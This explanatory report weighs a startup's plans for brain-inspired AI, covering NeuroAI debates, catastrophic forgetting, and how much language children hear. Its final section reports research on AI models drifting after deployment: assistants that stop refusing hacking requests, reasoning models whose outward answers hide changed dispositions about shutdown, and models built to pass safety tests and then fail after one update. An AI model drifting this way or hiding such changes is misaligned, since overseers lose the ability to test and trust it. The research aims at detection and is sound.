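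In 2020 researchers at Google compared the convolutional network with a transformer, which has much less knowledge of images built in. The transformer did worse after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. The structure borrowed from the cat had made up for limited data, and it was no longer needed when there was enough.

*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, adds two more reasons to doubt that AI needs the brain. Digital computers can easily do mathematical operations that networks of real neurons can't, so copying the brain may mean giving up useful tools. AI also improves at the speed of computer hardware, while neuroscience moves slowly. By the time Flourish understands a cortical column, LLMs may have overcome the problems that this understanding was supposed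 to solve.

Researchers who want neuroscience and AI to work together call their approach NeuroAI. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argued that neuroscience has long driven progress in AI and that governments and companies should pay for more basic research on the connection. Its 27 authors include LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of cortical columns resembles Flourish's. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must move and behave as capably as a real one.

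A common objection to brain-inspired AI is that airplanes don't flap their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* relays the NeuroAI reply that aircraft engineers never wanted to match a bird, whereas many AI researchers do want to match a human. It also points out that the Wright brothers studied birds closely. They seem to have learned something from how birds twist their wings to keep their balance, but they took only that idea and left out the flapping and the feathers. The example is a much stronger argument for looking for principles in the brain than for copying a connectome.

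*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists three weaknesses of current AI: it interacts poorly with the physical world, it learns in a way that makes it brittle, and it uses too much energy and data. The paper matches each problem with principles from neuroscience, such as designing a body and its controller together, or using chemical signals to control when and how fast a network learns. Flourish is working on the second and third problems. These weaknesses are a fair reason to try brain-inspired designs, but they aren't evidence that neuroscience offers the easiest fix.

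Supporters of NeuroAI also have to explain the transformer, which reshaped AI but owes little to neuroscience. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, traced citations between papers to try to measure the link between the fields. He found that it is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while AI researchers mostly take old ideas from neuroscience. He wrote that recent advances owe the brain "surprisingly little" in how they work.

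Two replies to Duarte appear on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page. The first is that citations miss the influence of people who moved between the fields. This is a good point. Demis Hassabis, for example, completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind. The second is that a growing number of AI papers are inspired by the brain. This point is weaker, because the number of AI papers of almost every kind has grown.

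David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford, has also spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta's Reality Labs, and he co-wrote the NeuroAI paper with 26 others. According to the summary published with his interview in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal secrets for AI in the long term. AI already helps in connectomics, where it does most of the tracing. The prospect of a long-term benefit to AI is encouraging for Flourish's science but less so for its schedule, especially coming from someone sympathetic to the idea.

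Sussillo has also discussed a possible answer to Sutton. The description of the podcast episode *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me* lists as a topic whether AI is now locked into GPUs and transformers. Transformers suit GPUs very well, so they get most of the money and computing power and improve fastest. A brain-like design that ran badly on GPUs could look worse than it is, but a company that also had to develop its own chip would need a lot more money.

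Sutton's argument counts more against some of Flourish's possible findings than others. The fly's pattern of links is a specific piece of built-in knowledge, which Sutton would expect more data to make unnecessary. A better way of learning would be a general method, and should become more valuable with more computing power. Flourish's most useful discovery would therefore be how the cortex learns, but that is also what a connectome shows least well.

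### One algorithm or several

When the founders speak of a "core algorithm", they assume that the brain has one. The best biological evidence for this is the similarity between areas of the cortex, and the ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual input. AI provides some support too. Transformers work well on text, images, sound and proteins, so one general method can learn many different things.

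But the cortex is only part of the brain. About 80% of a human's neurons are in the cerebellum, whose circuits are very different from a cortical column. The hippocampus is laid out differently from both. Flourish is studying columns and also developing a memory system modeled on the hippocampus, so its own plan seems to need at least two algorithms.

Experiments on synapses are also evidence against a single rule. In many parts of the brain, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving one. In part of an electric fish's brain, the same timing makes the synapse weaker. Some synapses in the hippocampus can strengthen even when the two events are seconds apart. These could all be ways of carrying out one deeper principle, such as reducing prediction errors, but nobody has shown that they are.

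Real brains also have much more varied parts than artificial networks, whose units are mostly alike. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) suggests that this variety could show researchers how to improve AI. An atlas published in 2023 sorted human brain cells into more than 3,000 types. Some of this variety may be an accident of evolution or do jobs, such as supplying energy, that computers handle differently. But if much of it matters for thinking, a short, simple algorithm will leave a lot out.

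Even an LLM depends on several choices by its developers rather than on one core algorithm. They choose a network design, a goal such as predicting the next word, a method for adjusting the weights, and the training data. Neuroscientist Adam Marblestone divided the brain's abilities in a similar way on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that how the brain learns so much from so little is perhaps "the quadrillion-dollar question" and that he didn't know the answer. He wants more money for neuroscience technology and has an interest in that funding, since he runs Convergent Research, which launched the brain-mapping group E11 Bio.

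According to Web Directions' *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a summary of that interview, evolution may have given different brain areas their own detailed training goals, which also change as a child develops. The cortex could then use much the same learning method everywhere and still depend on instructions from elsewhere. Some of these would probably come from older structures beneath the cortex, which control hunger, fear and other drives. If this hypothesis is right, it would be awkward for Flourish, because a map of a cortical column would show where fibers from those structures enter but not what instructions they carry.

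## Learning continuously and from less data

Flourish says it is solving AI's two hardest problems, power efficiency and continuous learning, according to the citybiz article that Simplify reprints. People keep learning all their lives, and they learn to speak from far fewer words than an LLM is trained on.

### What an LLM can learn after its release

Developers usually train an LLM, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. They may use feedback from users to train a later version, which they also test before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that this keeps safety tests valid, because people use the same model that the testers examined. Freezing also saves money. If every user had personal weights, a data center would have to fetch different weights for each conversation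 and would lose most of the savings from batching.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three ways an AI system can learn after release. The first two leave the model's weights unchanged and are already widely used. The system can learn within a conversation from the text in its context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at once. A user who pastes in three invoices can usually get a fourth in the same format, but the model loses the format when the conversation ends. The system can also save notes in outside storage and read them in later conversations. The third way, changing the weights, is still mostly a research topic.

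Notes are good for storing facts, such as the name of the owner's dog. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that puts all new information into a store outside the LLM, so adding it can't damage what the model has already learned. But the software has to find the right note when it's needed, and the model has to process it again every time, which uses energy. Notes are also a poor way to learn a skill, such as playing the violin.

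### How new training erases old learning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. Their small network learned the sums that include a one, such as 4 + 1, and then lost them while learning the sums that include a two.

It happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a home assistant sets the volume of its owner's music with two weights, which both start at zero. The volume equals the base weight during the day, and the base weight plus the evening weight in the evening. The owner likes a volume of 10 during the day, so daytime training raises the base weight to 10.

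The owner then spends a week correcting the assistant in the evenings, when the right volume is 2. At first it plays at 10, which is 8 too loud. Both weights are active in the evening, so training lowers each by 4, to 6 and −4. The evening volume is now right, but the daytime volume has fallen to 6 when the owner still wants 10. Weights of 10 and −8 would have worked at both times of day, but the evening data fits both pairs of weights equally well.

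An LLM has billions of shared weights, and nobody can label them "base" and "evening." Size doesn't seem to protect a model from forgetting either. *CLaaS* (2026) cites research in which larger LLMs forgot more.

### How the brain may avoid forgetting

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each side of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of it from both sides to treat the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American. Afterward, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, though he could learn new skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror. He also still remembered much of his earlier life, so the brain must keep older memories somewhere else.

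In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems. In their account, the hippocampus records each episode quickly, using a small and distinctive set of neurons, so that one memory hardly overlaps with the next. The cortex learns slowly, as the hippocampus replays these memories, especially during sleep, and each replay changes the synapses in the cortex a little. Since the new episodes arrive mixed with old ones, the cortex can learn what they have in common without losing what it knew before. The theory came partly from AI, because the three researchers knew that artificial networks suffer from catastrophic forgetting and asked why brains mostly don't.

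There is good evidence for replay. In 1994 McNaughton and Matthew Wilson reported that neurons in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. When later experimenters interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay, rats did worse at learning a maze. But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Rats that already knew the layout of an arena could learn a new location in one lesson, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it.

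A memory system modeled on the hippocampus would therefore cover only half of the theory. Flourish would also need a slow learner that can absorb the memories safely.

### Ways to protect old learning

The engineering method closest to the theory is also called replay. The program keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. In the volume example, it could alternate between daytime and evening music until the weights suit both.

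| Training step | Base weight | Evening weight | Daytime volume | Evening volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Evening | 6 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Daytime replay | 10 | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| Evening | 8 | −6 | 8 | 2 |
| Daytime replay | 10 | −6 | 10 | 4 |
| Evening | 9 | −7 | 9 | 2 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach 10 and −8. But someone has to store the old data, and a company that adapts another developer's LLM usually doesn't have it. Some researchers instead have the model generate practice examples, but their usefulness is limited by how much the model retains from its earlier training.

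Another method puts a penalty on changing important weights. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. After the first task, a program estimates how much each weight matters to it. During the second task, training tries to minimize:

error on the new task + λ × the sum, over all weights, of importance × (new value − old value)²

The number λ sets how strongly the program protects old learning. In the example, daytime music depends only on the base weight. Only moving that weight away from 10 therefore adds a penalty, and the total is lowest with the base weight at 10 and the evening weight at −8. The method needs no old data. But in a real network the importance of each weight is only an estimate, and after many tasks almost every weight matters to some earlier task, so the model has little room left to learn.

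Engineers can also freeze the old weights and train a small added module. With the base fixed at 10, only the evening weight could change, and it would settle at −8. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) froze an LLM and trained small modules that adjust its internal activity. Similar tasks share a module, and a penalty keeps the module close to its existing behavior when it learns a new task. Each task also gets a small private part that later tasks can't overwrite. Models trained this way forgot less than models trained with strong versions of LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to the weights. But modules accumulate as the model learns, and the system has to choose the right one.

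The last approach updates different parts of a network at different speeds. If the base weight learned a tenth as fast as the evening weight, it would fall by only 0.7 during the evening training, and the daytime volume would be 9.3 instead of 6. But the base weight would also take longer to adjust if the owner's taste changed. In late 2025 researchers at Google described Hope, an experimental language model with several sets of weights that update at different rates. Of these designs, Hope most closely resembles the brain's division between a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning cortex.

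### What these methods achieved in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results show much less forgetting, but still some. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of LLMs during new training to find where forgetting happens. Much of it was in the weights that score each possible next token, specifically in the rows for tokens that rarely occur in the new text. A likely reason is that every training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others, so the score of a token that never occurs can only fall.

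Their remedy is a one-line change to the program that adjusts the weights, and it needs no old data. They tried it on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven settings where training was stable, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without harming the new learning. Together with replay, it removed 79.8% when a Qwen model trained on Korean text. Repairing the damaged rows afterwards recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to work during training.

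In October 2025, a team that included Jessy Lin, then at Meta, tested a model with a large bank of added memory slots. To teach it new facts, the team changed only the slots that the model used unusually heavily for those facts. The model's score on general questions fell by 11% with this method, compared with 89% after ordinary training and 71% with LoRA, although all three versions learned the new facts about equally well.

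Continual learning already works well on some narrow industrial problems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from Bosch to predict when machines need maintenance. The factory introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and the model had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as retraining on the newest data. However, a maintenance model's job is better defined than a general assistant's.

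A consumer device would also have to learn many more times than the models in these experiments. An 11% loss is a good result for one batch of facts, but it would be disastrous if it happened every night. Even if the device lost only 1% of an old skill with each nightly update to its weights, it would have less than 3% of that skill left after a year, unless something restored it.

### Where Flourish and its rivals fit

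SiliconANGLE says Flourish's memory system will reduce the data needed for training, while i-SCOOP says it would let models keep learning without expensive retraining and calls the continuously learning model a prototype. One system could do both, but these are different achievements, because a model that learns quickly from a few examples can also forget them quickly.

None of the reports explains how the memory or the prototype works, and no technical description of either seems to be public. "Hippocampus-inspired" could refer to replay, an external store, a bank of memory slots or something new. Flourish may be building on earlier work by Greg Wayne, who introduced the Neural Turing Machine with two DeepMind colleagues in 2014. This network learns to write to a separate memory and read from it. Wayne's experience would be useful for a similar design, but the idea is more than ten years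 old and didn't require a map of the cortex.

The company could make its claim much easier to judge by publishing its model's scores on old and new tasks after, say, 100 rounds of learning, alongside the scores of an ordinary LLM that uses replay.

Lin later co-founded Engram with Dan Biderman, whose work showed that LoRA reduces forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as an employee of several years would. Like Flourish, Engram draws on computational neuroscience, but it will probably have a product to test well before Flourish's cortical research produces anything.

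Memorious, a startup co-founded by Harvard neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman, relies on stored records instead. Harvard IQSS's *Memorious* (2025) describes the startup's "Memorome," an organized record of a user's conversations, documents, photos and locations, which the software searches for whatever is relevant at the moment. This approach avoids catastrophic forgetting and may be all the continual learning many people want from an assistant. Flourish will have to show that its model can learn things that stored records can't provide.

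### How much language a child hears

Reardon argues that AI should learn from less data because children do. In the citybiz article, he says it is wrong that an AI should have to "read every book ever written 20 times over in order to learn English," when a baby does it with "a couple hundred thousand utterances."

Both figures are exaggerated. People use short sentences with small children, so 200,000 utterances, at about five words each, would be a million words. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. At that rate, Reardon's baby would have been listening for one to ten months, and few babies that age can say more than a word or two. By their third birthday, children have heard about 4 to 40 million words.

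Google counted about 130 million different books in 2010. If each had 80,000 words, reading them all 20 times would mean reading some 200 trillion words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, about a seventh of that total.

The real gap between children and language models is still enormous. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a range of 100 million to a billion, but the upper end is hardly possible, since someone would have to talk to the child at 150 words a minute for more than 23 hours a day. Even if a 13-year-old has heard 100 million words, Qwen3 was trained on about 270,000 times as many.

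But Qwen3 used that text to learn dozens of other languages besides English, as well as computer programming and a vast number of facts that no child knows. A fairer test is to give a model only as many words as a child hears.

### What models learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge has run this test every year since 2023. Researchers train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, including transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books and film subtitles. One of the benchmarks, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim." A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

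*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models came close on grammar to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on more than a trillion words. So an AI system can learn most of English grammar from much less text.

The models were much worse at understanding. They scored below both people and Llama on a set of language-comprehension tasks, and little better than the 50% expected from guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. They also didn't learn to do new tasks from examples in the prompt, an ability that earlier research found only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar split in models trained on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months had heard. Their grammar improved acceptably with more data, but they gained less on meaning and world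 knowledge than models trained on AI-generated text.

More text helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. One version of GPT-BERT, the design that won in 2024, scored 57.3 on the language tasks in the 2025 challenge after training on 10 million words, and 63.0 with 100 million words and a larger network. None of the new entries in the 100-million-word category beat it. The most effective entries across the challenge changed the network's design or its training goal, which is encouraging for a company looking for new designs. Arranging the text from easy to hard was the most popular idea, but it helped less.

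The contest is also easier than childhood in some ways. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that speech to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text. Models may also go through their text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organizers argue that people can revisit experiences in memory. Replay in the hippocampus partly supports this, but nobody remembers 100 million words word for word.

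### What children have besides words

Children may need fewer words than text-only models because they get so much other information, which would make the comparison unfair. A child who hears the word "ball" can usually see a ball, pick it up and throw it. Adults also point at things and watch where the child is looking.

BabyLM's organizers tried to test this by letting researchers add images or have a larger model correct the small one, as a parent might. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that in 2025 no entry trained on images beat the organizers' examples, and no entry trained with a teacher beat the best text-only ones. A separate paper at the same workshop did get better results with images. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for years of handling things, so these results do little to answer the objection. If the objection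 is right, Cortex AI may need a body, or at least a camera and microphone, as much as it needs a better algorithm.

Children also inherit a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider, because the speech they hear fits too many possible grammars. BabyLM's grammar scores weaken that argument, since the models start with no rules specific to language. But Bazin and colleagues note that most models trained on realistic amounts of text still score below people on grammar tests overall, and that training models on speech to children doesn't consistently help. Models and children probably learn in different ways.

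Frank found one of the differences using parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, collected several times per child between the ages of 8 and 36 months in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word rise with age raised to a power, κ. If learning were a steady accumulation of experience, κ would be 1, and a 10% increase in age would raise the odds by 10%. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the same increase in age raises the odds 2.7-fold.

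Frank also trained a small LLM on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and its κ stayed around 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it. By preschool, a child can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo, but the LLM never reached the stage of learning words that quickly.

Frank suggests two causes. Children's memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and the words they already know help them work out new ones. Either cause would complicate Flourish's search. If brain maturation matters, the company may have to study young brains at several ages. If children mostly learn how to learn, the ability depends on their experience as well as their circuits, and engineers may be able to train it into an LLM without knowing how the cortex does it.

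### Testing a model that keeps changing

A model that learns from its users may stop behaving as it did when it passed its safety tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies people, it will gradually stop refusing, even if no one attacks it.

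Ordinary retraining already causes such changes. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites research showing that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training, and notes that the usual remedies for forgetting protect task performance rather than safe behavior. A model could therefore still write code well but no longer refuse requests when it should.

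Kaplan (2026) showed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a tester can miss the change. He trained two small LLMs on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then asked them about other things, such as whether they would accept being shut down. One model, which reasons before it answers, gave answers that looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful, and they changed noticeably only at 90%. But with its reasoning switched off, the model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. This matters for low-power devices because switching off reasoning is an easy way to save energy.

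More tests before release can't solve the problem. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no number of questions put to a model can guarantee how it will behave after its weights change, even if the new data is harmless. They also made LLMs that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty, then failed after a single update. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave as it goes on learning if someone has tampered with it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile, because the researchers designed these ones to fail.

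Testing again after every update would be too expensive, and a model that learns from its tests might just get better at passing them. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest putting a system through long simulated periods of use before release, pausing its learning at intervals to test it, and training other software to predict how its behavior will change. They warn that small differences in experience could lead to very different behavior. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay, adds that months of real memories would be hard to imitate in a test.

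Home devices make this worse, because a million devices with different owners would become a million different models. Flourish could limit how far each one may drift from the version it tested, and reset any that go too far. A separate memory like the hippocampus would help, since the company could erase it and get the tested model back. But if the device later moved those memories into its main weights, much as the brain moves memories out of the hippocampus, Flourish would also have to restore a saved copy of the original weights, and the owner would lose everything the device had learned.
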